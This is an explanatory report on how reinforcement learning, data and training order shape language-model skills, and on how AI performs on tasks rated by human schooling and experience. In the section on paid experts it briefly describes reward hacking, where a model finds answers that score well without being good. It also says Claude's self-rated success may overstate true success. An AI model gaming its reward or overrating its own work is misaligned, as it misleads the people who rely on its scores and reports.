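Several later studies agree with Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a model solved only after training, and the base model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same crossover in a test that cost about three dollars, though it used only 30 problems.

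Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their starting models, all of which could already reason at length. Under tight length limits, much of the improvement came from finishing within the limit. With more room, the gains came mostly from making fewer mistakes. Problems that the starting model failed to solve in eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang then resampled or read 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% of these apparent discoveries held up.

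Tool use seemed more likely to be a new ability, because web pages contain few examples of it. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their finished versions on three sets of agent tasks. In simulated online shopping, the base version of the largest Gemma 4 model tested solved more than 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the finished version solved 56%. The finished version solved 26% of tasks every time, up from 0%, but failed every attempt on 44%, up from 12%.

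These comparisons have some weaknesses. Oh and colleagues gave the base models extra help with instructions and tool formats, and turned off the finished models' extended reasoning. The finished models had also gone through other kinds of training, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

#### Evidence for new abilities

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. After practicing on these pairs, a model with 4 billion adjustable numbers scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% for a model that practiced on single problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models then solved problems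 with more numbers and with arrangements of operations that weren't in the training problems.

New strategies are harder for AI systems to learn. *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on separate mathematical skills, in one case from 13% to about 80%. The gains were limited when problems combined two skills, and accuracy stayed near zero in most cases that called for a different approach.

Longer training and larger models may enable AI systems to solve more problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that prolonged training enabled models to solve some problems that had been out of reach, while progress stalled on others. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), Tang, Cao and colleagues trained a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, using no human-written reasoning. The model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME after the first stage of training. They describe an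 early "discovery" phase, in which the model becomes able to solve more problems, and a longer phase of sharpening.

Sharpening better describes most of the published experiments, but it can still produce abilities that are new for practical purposes. Suppose a task has 40 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a trillion attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the long task 13% of the time. Nobody would have found the solution by sampling from the base model, although a critic could say it was always among that model's possible outputs.

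Most of the experiments also used fairly small models, and leading laboratories rarely release the base models needed for the same comparison. It is therefore uncertain whether sharpening alone could have led to the AI proofs of 2026. On either view, a model needs pretraining that makes some successes likely enough for trial and error to find. Trial and error can replace many missing steps in mathematics partly because so many other steps are written down.

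### Paying experts

When no program can check the work, developers can pay people to write out the steps themselves or grade a model's steps. Zelikman and colleagues thought it infeasible to collect human-written reasoning for every interesting kind of problem. But developers now pay for a lot of it, as Dwarkesh Patel's remark about hiring hundreds of experts for a single skill suggests.

Experts' answers can have the same gaps as other finished work. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that human-written answers often omit the moments when someone checks a result or reconsiders an approach. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek gathered thousands of examples of clear, conversational reasoning for the final R1. An early version trained on these examples followed instructions much better but scored only 59.0% on AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero.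 DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. The finished R1 scored 79.8% after more reinforcement learning and training on about 800,000 further examples, including the best answers from an earlier version, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains.

Grading is easier than writing, but human grading is far too slow to replace a grading program directly. If experts had spent five minutes on each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, they would have needed about 444,000 hours, or more than 200 years of full-time work. At $100 an hour, that would have cost $44 million.

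Developers therefore often train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, though its own earlier model judged them. A model in training can find answers that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this risk increase with longer training, so it used preference scores in only the last 400 of 1,700 rounds. For writing and similar tasks, it relied on human-made examples and a few hundred rounds of reinforcement learning.

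### Why mathematics is easier to practice than medicine or law

The methods differ in what they cost and in the feedback they need:

| Source of steps | Main cost | Checkable answer needed? | Delay of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing records | Collecting and filtering text | No | None during training |
| Reconstructed thoughts | Computation | Yes for STaR; no for ordinary text | Very short, because the answer or text already exists |
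| Trial and error | Computation, problems and a checker | Yes, or a reliable grader | From under a second to years |
| Paid experts | Wages | No, but experts have to agree on what is good | Minutes to days |

Mathematics does well on every row of the table. Textbooks contain exercises at each level, a program can check a numerical answer almost instantly, and software such as Lean can check every line of a proof. A person who solved ten problems a day for 300 days a year would need almost 1,800 years to make as many attempts as R1-Zero did. Computing time can therefore replace decades of human practice. The same is not true of choosing which questions are worth asking, because no program can check those choices.

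Medicine can require just as many years of human training, but much of its feedback is slow. R1-Zero's 10,400 training rounds would take about a week if each lasted a minute, but 52,000 years if each required a five-year study of patients. More computers wouldn't solve this, because each round starts with the model the previous one produced.

Developers can use old medical records to avoid the wait, and this works well for questions like whether a scan showed a tumor. It works less well for choosing treatments, because the records show what happened under the treatment doctors chose but not what would have happened under another one. A Go program, by contrast, can return to the same position and try a different move.

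In law, feedback is often disputed as well as slow, and some parts of a legal memo are easier to check than others. A program can confirm that the cited decisions exist and that no later court has overturned them. But two good lawyers may still disagree about which argument is strongest, and the ruling that would test the memo's prediction may come two years later, or not at all if the client settles.

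## The order in which language models learn skills

Medical students learn arithmetic before chemistry and chemistry before pharmacology, but developers usually shuffle a language model's pretraining documents, so a page about heart surgery may come just before one about adding fractions. If models still learned skills in the order people do, a skill's place in that order would help predict how much data a model needs to learn it.

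Researchers can test this because some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. They give each checkpoint the same tests and record when each skill first passes a threshold. The threshold can be a fixed accuracy, such as 50%, or a fraction of the model's best accuracy on that skill. This choice can reverse the order, as these made-up figures show:

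| Share of pretraining completed | Accuracy at spelling | Accuracy at long division |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 15% |
| 25% | 45% | 28% |
| 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 100% | 90% | 30% |

With a fixed threshold of 50%, the model learns spelling by the halfway point and never learns long division. If the threshold is instead half of the model's best score on each skill, it learns long division first, because its best score on long division is 30% and it only has to reach 15%.

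### How far models agree with one another

Liu, Sun and colleagues proposed in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) that all language models learn skills in much the same order during pretraining, which they called an "implicit curriculum". They tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 tasks, using about 20 checkpoints per model. Fifty-three of the tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 were composites, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

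The models learned to copy a string first. They also learned early to make simple changes to strings, find facts in a passage and work out whom a pronoun refers to. They learned multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning late. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned the skills averaged 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. The correlation was 0.87 for two models from one project, one trained mainly on code and the other mainly on ordinary text.

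This agreement depends heavily on using fixed thresholds. Liu and colleagues compared several definitions across 36 pairs of models:

| When a model counts as having learned a task | Mean correlation | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Reaches 80% and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Reaches half of its own best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Reaches 80% of its own best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 |

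They defend the fixed thresholds on the grounds that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score without being able to do the task. This is reasonable, but fixed thresholds also make agreement between models easier to find. Every task that a model never learns ties for last place, so the rankings of two models that fail at the same tasks will match on those tasks whatever happened during training. The 0.81 therefore partly reflects that the same tasks are hard for different models, and not only that the models learn tasks in a similar order.

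A fixed threshold is still useful for predicting how hard a task is for AI, because it measures how much training a model needs to reach a given level. But a high correlation between models doesn't show that they learn in the same order as people. Many of these tasks have no human order to compare with, since nobody teaches children to do things like turn "child" into "NERDLIHC".

### School mathematics

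Schools teach mathematics in a set order. MathCAMPS, a set of test questions from 2024, covers 44 skills from the Common Core, a widely used US curriculum, from kindergarten to eighth grade. The average accuracy of the 23 models tested fell from 87% on kindergarten skills to 38% on eighth-grade skills, though models did better on sixth-grade skills than on fifth-grade ones.

The test questions probably explain part of this exception. One sixth-grade skill is to solve problems by writing equations such as *x* + *p* = *q*. But Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) found in *LittleLearner* that the questions testing this skill were just like third-grade subtraction problems. In one, a farmer sells 78 of his 414 grapes, and the task is to find how many are left. Other sixth-grade skills require students to calculate fluently or to use a particular method of division, and a test that checks only final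 answers can't measure either.

Averages also hide large differences between models on individual skills. Claude 3 Opus scored 89% overall and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 86%, but on word problems with adding and subtracting fractions, Opus scored 70% and Sonnet 34%. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked third overall but 19th at the kindergarten skill of finding the number that makes ten when added to a given number.

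All of these models are now old, and the leading models have probably become too good at school mathematics for grade averages to reveal much of an order, since two models already had perfect mathematics scores in the comparison with schoolchildren. In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) tried to make models fail at chosen school skills while keeping others, so that trainee teachers could practice on them. They warn that a model may still use its stronger abilities when the prompt tells it to act like a student who lacks them.

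#### Mathematics during pretraining

The scores of finished models show which skills are harder, but not when the models learned them, so MathCAMPS also tested checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters. After 28,000 training steps, Pythia was best at adding and subtracting within 5, a kindergarten skill. By 57,000 steps, two kinds of first-grade word problems were also among its best skills. Around the middle of training, it started to become competent at evaluating expressions with exponents, a sixth-grade skill.

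This fits the school order only roughly. The analysis included only the seven skills on which the final checkpoint scored at least 30%, so it can't show the order of the other 37.

A later version of the work used checkpoints of Olmo, an openly released model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) reports that the skills tended to appear in an order that correlates with the school curriculum, with simple arithmetic before algebra. A correlation allows many exceptions, such as the sixth-grade exponents.

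It can also be unclear whether a model has learned a skill at all. GPT-4o solved 90% of one type of fraction problem, but when it also had to answer follow-up questions, such as adding another fraction to the result, it got everything right only 61% of the time. Phi-2, a much smaller model, fell from 57% to 8% on multiplying and dividing fractions. A stricter test could therefore place these skills later in the order.

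### How children learn language

Like language models, children learn their first language without a syllabus, so in that respect language is a fairer comparison than school mathematics. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of GPT-2 from different random starting points and tested them every 100 training steps. Each test question was a pair of sentences, and the model passed if it assigned the grammatical one a higher probability.

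The researchers compared three of the tests with earlier data on 54 Hebrew-speaking children between 18 months and 6 years old. The children first used simple sentences, then questions with words like "what", and then relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw sang". In 46 of the 48 runs, GPT-2 learned to match subjects with verbs in these three kinds of sentences in the same order.

Evanson and colleagues calculate that this would be almost impossible by chance, but their calculation treats the runs as independent. All 48 runs used the same design and text, so they are closer to one observation repeated many times. Three items can be arranged in six ways, so a single comparison has a one-in-six chance of matching by luck.

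The tests also differed, because the children had to produce a structure in everyday speech while the models only had to prefer the right verb form. Models can often do that by matching the verb to the nearest noun. This shortcut works for "the cat of the lady is hungry" but fails for "the cat of the ladies is hungry". When the shortcut gave the wrong answer, the small models never did better than chance on relative clauses. A larger GPT-2, trained on about 200 times as much text, got more than 75% of such cases right.

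The models' skills improved together but at different speeds, which looks like a sequence of stages. Across all the skills they eventually learned, scores on 95% of the tests were already improving within the first 300 steps.

#### First words

Vocabulary lets researchers compare models with children across hundreds of words. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) examined whether the order in which models learn words helps predict when children learn them. The models' order added nothing useful to the prediction once the researchers had accounted for a word's frequency, its part of speech and how concrete its meaning is.

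Researchers also trained models on the language that individual children heard, to test whether the models could help predict which words each child could say. The models helped slightly, but counting how often each word occurred helped more. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports that children become more efficient at learning words as they go along, while language models don't.

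Models and children may both learn common words early without learning them in the same way. Frequency could also explain much of the similarity in the order they learn syntax, since simple sentences are more common than nested ones. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of frequency and complexity.

### Why later-taught skills tend to come later

Within mathematics, and perhaps within grammar, skills that people learn later tend to be harder for models or to appear later in their training. This may be because later skills build on earlier ones, appear less often in the training text, or involve longer problems.

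#### Prerequisites

The composite tasks give the most direct evidence about prerequisites. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite appeared no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it appeared before only one of them, and in three before both. If the order were random, with no ties, a composite would come after both of its components only a third of the time.

But composite skills would reach a given accuracy threshold later than their components even if models didn't need to learn the components first. Suppose a model forms 80% of its "-ing" words correctly and capitalizes 80% of words correctly. If the errors are independent, it will do both correctly only 64% of the time, so the composite falls short of an 80% threshold that both components have reached.

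Something more than this multiplication may also be involved. Liu and colleagues used other tasks that the model represented similarly internally to predict how its accuracy on each composite task would develop. When they used only simple tasks, their average prediction error rose by 13.5 percentage points. Composite tasks therefore seem to share a requirement that their separate parts lack, perhaps the ability to combine steps.

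All three cases in which models learned a composite task before either of its components involved giving a first letter. This may be because the separate first-letter task used whole sentences, while the composites used single words, which could have made the separate task harder than the first-letter step in the composites.

The human order of prerequisites is a worse guide to how language models learn school mathematics. Li and colleagues trained LittleLearner, a model with 5 billion parameters, on web text filtered to exclude anything taught after fifth grade. It was better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, which children learn first. A second model, trained in the same way on unfiltered text, didn't follow the school order either.

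The earlier results on parity show that including easier components in the data can make a skill much easier to learn. They don't imply that a model needs the same components as a child, or needs them in the same order.

#### Frequency

At least for language, the age at which people learn words helps predict which texts are hard for a model, but word frequency is a better predictor. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.73 between trained models' error on a text and a score based on word frequency. The correlation with the age at which people learn the words was 0.62.

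For mathematics, LittleLearner is closer to an experiment, because its developers removed material for later grades from the training data and kept the training method the same. It did about as well as the unfiltered model on elementary school problems, but fell behind as the grade level rose. After further training on worked examples, it scored 34.0% on problems up to fifth grade and 6.0% on later ones. With three more worked examples in the prompt, it scored 36.8% and 5.9%. Reinforcement learning on problems from all grades helped it no more than practice on elementary problems alone.

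Exposure to later material is therefore important, but it isn't enough. A smaller model trained on unfiltered text scored 4.6% on the later problems. Its score more than doubled, to 10.3%, when the researchers made every digit a separate token, a change that has no counterpart in a child's education.

Complete removal is also an extreme case, so it doesn't show how much of the ordinary decline from grade to grade comes from later topics being somewhat rarer in web text.

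#### Length

Question length can't explain the decline. In the version of MathCAMPS that Li and colleagues used, questions averaged 28 words up to fifth grade and 23 words in later grades. Sentences were also slightly shorter in the later grades.

The length of the solution is a more promising explanation, since longer solutions leave more room for mistakes. If mistakes at different steps are independent, a model needs the following accuracy at each step to reach a threshold of 50%:

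| Steps in the solution | Accuracy needed per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 10 | 93% |

A model that gradually becomes more reliable at every step will therefore pass the threshold on short problems first. It would master the problems in order of length even if they all used the same skill and were equally common in the data.

A study of counting fits this account. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026), a model learned small numbers before large ones whether the examples went from 1 to 10, from 10 to 1 or in random order. The paper attributes this pattern to the counting task itself.

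The number of steps might explain LittleLearner's odd results with division. Dividing 8,436 by 4 means working out four digits (2,109), while dividing it by 37 means working out only three (228). Children find the second problem harder because they have to estimate how many times 37 goes into a number. For a model, the extra digit in the first problem may matter more, though nobody seems to have tested this.

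On current evidence, exposure and the number of steps in a problem explain more of the order in which models learn skills within a subject than prerequisites do. The three are hard to separate in a school curriculum, because teachers tend to teach problems with fewer steps first and build later lessons on them.

### Comparing different subjects

The order in which humans learn skills predicts much less across subjects. MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020, covers 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 47% on college medicine, 35% on college mathematics and 30% on elementary mathematics, where guessing would score 25%.

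The gap between the two kinds of mathematics could be chance, because the test had only 100 questions on college mathematics. The gap between medicine and elementary mathematics, where GPT-3 did better on medicine, is too large to be chance. Many of the medical questions required facts that GPT-3 could have picked up from text, while the elementary mathematics questions often required a calculation, and GPT-3 had to choose an answer without writing out any working. Current models can write out their working, so this reversal is weak evidence about them.

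The reversal still shows why models may not learn different subjects in the order schools teach them. Medical students have already passed elementary mathematics because schools and universities require it, but recognizing the name of a disease doesn't depend on long division. A model can learn either without the other, and will probably first learn whichever has more training text and needs fewer steps.

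In the implicit curriculum study, models generally learned simple facts about the world, such as which currency a country uses, before multistep arithmetic, such as adding 3 and 4 and then doubling the result. Most children can do that calculation years before they can name many currencies.

Spelling backward is a more extreme case. A child who can read can usually spell a short word backward, while learning French takes years. The models learned to translate single words between English and French, but on most composite tasks that involved reversing a word, their accuracy stayed near zero throughout training. This is probably because a model receives a common word as a single token, so it has no direct access to the letters.

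## AI results on tasks graded by schooling and experience

Nobody seems to have tested AI models on a broad sample of tasks rated by how much training a person needs to do them. Some organizations have come fairly close by sorting tasks according to schooling or years of experience, or by comparing models with people whose qualifications they know.

### Success by years of schooling

The largest dataset of this kind comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. For the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from the Claude.ai app and a million exchanges from its API, which mostly serves businesses that build Claude into their own software. All are from one week in November 2025, and most used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

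Claude itself estimated from each transcript how many years of schooling someone would need to understand the user's request, how long a person would take to do the task with and without Claude, and whether Claude had succeeded. Anthropic then averaged these estimates for each task on the US government's list of occupational tasks.

On Claude.ai, the success rate was 70% for tasks that needed less than a high school education and 66% for tasks that needed a college degree, a small difference. If the less advanced tasks needed ten years of schooling on average, which is a guess, the success rate fell by about two-thirds of a percentage point per additional year.

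Anthropic estimates that Claude sped up high-school-level tasks by a factor of 9 and college-level tasks by a factor of 12, so an hour of work would take about seven minutes at the high-school level and five at the college level. The factor also goes up when people are slower on their own, so the larger speedup doesn't mean that college-level tasks are easier for Claude. A slightly higher failure rate needn't make AI less useful for advanced work, since Anthropic found larger gains on tasks that needed more schooling even after allowing for failures.

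Claude also succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. On the API, it succeeded at around 60% of tasks under an hour and roughly 45% of those of five hours or more. A straight line through the API data reaches 50% success at 3.5 hours, while the line for Claude.ai would reach it only at about 19 hours. One likely reason is that people using Claude.ai can split up a task and correct mistakes along the way, whereas each API record contains a single request and response.

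Requests that need more schooling probably tend to take longer too, so working time could account for some of the four-point drop from tasks below high school level to college-level tasks. The subject of a request can matter more than either schooling or working time. Requests for help with software needed about 13.8 years of schooling, and Claude succeeded at 61% of them. Requests about everyday personal matters needed about nine years, and Claude succeeded at 78%. This 17-point gap is about four times as large as the four-point drop, although the two subjects differ by less than five years of schooling. Errors in code are also easy to notice, which may make software users harder to satisfy and Claude's ratings stricter.

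#### What Claude's ratings measure

The schooling estimate reflects how much schooling a person needs to understand the request, which may be much less than they need to do the task. A ninth-grader can understand a request to prove Fermat's last theorem, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and checked that occupations with higher schooling estimates employ more college graduates. It concluded that the ratings are directionally correct but not exact. They are accurate enough to distinguish legal research from recipe requests, but too imprecise to rely much on a difference of four points.

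True success may also decline more steeply than the ratings show, because Claude may overlook more mistakes in advanced work. If it noticed 90% of its failures on the simpler tasks but only 70% on college-level ones, and never mistook a success for a failure, the true success rates would be 67% and 51%, a gap of about 15 points instead of four. These detection rates are invented, but a difference in that direction is plausible, since people also find it harder to spot mistakes in difficult work.

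Users also affect the results, because they decide what to ask. A lawyer who has seen Claude get a type of contract wrong will probably stop asking about it, and that type of contract will disappear from the data. Anthropic acknowledges that this could make success rates look too high. If people are more careful about delegating advanced work, the decline in success with schooling would also look too small.

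#### Later editions of the index

In *Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The difference was about three points when it compared users with the same narrowly defined tasks. This rose to four after Anthropic adjusted for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

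These longer-term users also made requests that required more schooling. Since they succeed more often, they probably raise the success rate for advanced tasks, and the decline might be steeper if the same people made every request. The difference in success rate between new and longer-term users is about as large as the entire difference between the schooling levels.

The average request needed slightly less schooling in February 2026 than in November 2025 (11.9 years compared with 12.2). So Claude's overall success rate could have shifted even if Claude hadn't changed, because people were asking for different things.

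For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) surveyed users about their jobs and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their usage. People with at least 15 years of work experience estimated the share of their tasks that AI could do at about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that requires judgment and an understanding of context.

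This is some evidence that experience makes work harder for AI in a way that schooling doesn't, and it fits the payroll data on codified and tacit knowledge. But the evidence consists of opinions, and experienced people also tend to have different jobs, with more managing and less drafting. They may also have more reason to think that nobody can replace them.

### Years of experience in cybersecurity

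Tests of AI in cybersecurity measure experience more directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its shorter tests into four levels according to the experience a person would typically need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70:

| Level | Typical human experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
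| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The boundaries between experience levels are rough. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines the apprentice level as less than a year of experience. In many of the tasks, the model must find a piece of text hidden in a practice system, so a program can check whether it succeeded.

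The best models improved quickly at both ends of the scale:

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Less than 9% success at apprentice level |
| Early 2024 | Just over 10% at apprentice level |
| April 2025 | No model had completed an expert task before this month |
| 2025 | About 50% at apprentice level |
| April 2026 | 73% at expert level |

The last figure, for Claude Mythos Preview, comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It isn't directly comparable with the apprentice figures, because AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the expert tasks and 2.5 million on the easier ones.

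Within this field, models became competent at the levels in roughly the order people do, so human experience was a reasonable guide to the order of AI progress but a poor guide to its speed. A person with three years of experience needs at least seven more to reach the expert level, whereas the best models went from no successes on expert tasks to a 73% success rate in about a year. The levels also overlapped, since models were completing a few expert tasks while still failing about half of the apprentice ones.

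Even the order might not be due to experience itself, because tasks for experts probably also take longer. AISI's working times show that length quickly became less of an obstacle. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview completed, on every attempt, all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did almost as well.

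AISI has since turned to much larger simulated networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two models solved AISI's hardest simulation in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI planted no route through this network, so the models had to find their own. The result shows continued progress on difficult work, but the simulation has no rating in years of experience.

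### Questions for people with doctorates

A PhD usually takes at least four years after college. If training time largely determined AI difficulty, models should have reached the level of PhD holders on different tasks within a field at about the same time. AISI's tests in biology and chemistry suggest otherwise:

| Task | When a model first outperformed experts |
|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | Early 2024 |
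| Written questions about what went wrong in an experiment | Mid-2024 |
| Questions about experiments that include photographs | Mid-2025 |

More than a year passed between the first and last of these dates. The photographs probably explain much of the delay, because models have trouble with images. The photographs are the easy part for people, because PhD students spend years in a laboratory and almost inevitably learn what a contaminated dish looks like.

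PhD holders or similar professionals scored only 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. By 2025, the best model's biology score was about 60% higher than the experts', or around 61%. A biologist who has spent ten years on one family of proteins may know little about the topic of the next question, while a model has been trained on text about both. These tests therefore compare specialists with a generalist, and part of the specialists' training went into depth that most of the questions don't test.

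*GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) measured how much specialist training helped people answer 448 multiple-choice science questions. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant subject answered 65% correctly. Highly educated people from other fields got 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

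On GPQA, people with years of training in the right field scored about 31 points higher than people without it, even when the latter had half an hour to search for answers. The strongest system based on GPT-4 scored 39% at the time. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the hardest part of GPQA from its index of model performance because models had nearly mastered it. GPQA is a clear example of questions that require long human training but didn't stay hard for AI, though multiple-choice science is also unusually well covered by textbooks and very easy to check.

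### Professional work

Professionals train for more than exams, so several groups now test models on tasks closer to everyday professional work. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations to turn their own work into tasks, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Other professionals then compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first round, they judged the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time.

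The professionals in GDPval had an average of about 14 years of experience, but it would be a mistake to place the benchmark at 14 years on a chart of training time. An accountant with 14 years of experience still does some work that a second-year accountant could do, and GDPval doesn't record how much experience each task needs. Because all the professionals were experienced, the results also don't show whether models do better on work for beginners.

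Newer tests of professional work give strikingly different impressions:

- Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take people several hours. The best model listed there scored 75.5%.
- Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested models on specialist work in 11 fields, which also include finance and law. The best model scored 12%.
- Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None of them met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

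Bankers, lawyers and researchers all train for many years, so human training time can't explain why AI results range from 12% to 75.5%. Most of that range must come from differences in the tasks and the grading. For example, a memo can earn most of the available points even if no manager would send it to a client.

Benchmark designers also have a reason to choose tasks that current models fail, since a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. Artificial Analysis replaced GPQA with harder tests, including simulated office projects that last several weeks. This is sensible for measuring progress, but it makes the "expert" tasks in use at any time disproportionately ones AI hasn't mastered. Comparing them with a random sample of simple tasks would make expert work look harder for AI than it is.

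### Results for whole occupations

Another approach avoids hand-picked tests by looking at every occupation. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 whether access to a language model could cut the time for each occupational task by at least half without lowering quality. They called such tasks "exposed" and gave half weight to those that would also need additional software. They then calculated what share of workers in each job zone had occupations with an exposure score above 50%:

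| Job zone | Share of workers in highly exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| 1 (little or no preparation) | 0% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 5 (extensive preparation) | 26% |

So exposure rises with human preparation until the last step. Actual use of Claude follows a similar pattern. Anthropic estimates that the average task in the US economy needs 13.2 years of schooling, while the average task people bring to Claude needs 14.4.

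Neither result shows that a long-trained skill is easier for AI than a short-trained one of the same kind. Many occupations in the lowest zones involve cleaning, carrying or cooking, which a language model cannot do, so the comparison is mostly between physical work and work with text. Exposure also measures how much time people could save, and a tool that fails fairly often can still save time.

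Anthropic's estimates have an advantage over job zones because they cover individual tasks. Legal secretaries typically have a high school education, but searching for court decisions relevant to a case gets an estimate of 17.7 years because it resembles lawyers' work. The method works less well for skills learned outside school. Anthropic's example is connecting wires to circuit breakers, which takes expertise but gets a low estimate. If the estimates included apprenticeships, more of the hard physical tasks would count as needing long training, and the relation between training and AI use would probably weaken.

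#### Radiologists and mammograms

AI can be much more useful in one occupation than in another that needs equally long training. Anthropic found that Claude had high success rates on radiologists' two most time-consuming tasks, interpreting images and writing reports. Claude's successes on microbiologists' tasks didn't include their most time-consuming work, hands-on research with laboratory equipment.

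Claude's rating of its own answers is weak evidence about radiology, since a wrong interpretation can look convincing. A large randomized trial in Sweden provides much better evidence for one type of scan, the mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 women who had routine breast screening. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. The AI group had no more false alarms than the other group, and earlier results showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

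The trial tested doctors working with AI, so it didn't measure how well the system would do alone. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance. Even so, AI clearly helped with a task normally done by people with a decade or more of training. Mammograms also suit AI well because old records show which women had cancer.

### Research mathematics

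Mathematicians train for about as long as radiologists do, and even people with several decades of experience fail to solve the hardest problems in mathematics. To test models on such work, Epoch AI asked more than 60 mathematicians to write new problems whose answers a program could check. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that these problems typically take specialists hours or days. Each of the six models they tested in November 2024 solved less than 2% of the problems, though the best models already scored over 90% on older mathematics tests.

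The mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the research-level problems and thought that, in the near term, anyone without a real expert in the field would need something like a graduate student working with AI and algebra software to solve them. Models have since progressed faster than that suggests. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 solved 40.3% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath and 14.6% in the fourth, which contains the hardest research-level problems. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, 2026) reported a new record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability.

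The tiers don't isolate training time, because a fourth-tier problem usually demands more knowledge, more original ideas and more work. FrontierMath's technical report describes three ratings that separate these:

| Rating | What it measures | Closest human measure |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Knowledge needed, from high school (1) to research level (5) | Training time |
| Creativity | Hours an expert would need to find the key ideas | Working time |
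| Execution | Hours needed to get the answer once the ideas are clear | Working time |

These ratings would allow a comparison close to the one needed for Daniel Filan's example of multiplication and a differential equation. A researcher could take problems with the same creativity and execution ratings and see whether models do worse when the background rating is higher. All the answers are equally easy to check, so differences in checking couldn't explain the result. The result would still apply only to mathematics, and the ratings are mathematicians' estimates.

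#### Proofs of open problems

AI systems have also solved problems that no amount of human training had been enough for. The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous, but it wasn't the only one in late 2026:

- OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in October, along with a version that a computer had checked, as it describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).
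- Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem in December with a five-page paper. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind leaves some smaller part of its space in place, and a model found a counterexample. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras discusses the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).
- Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the AI agents that did the work, according to the news site Radar Digital.

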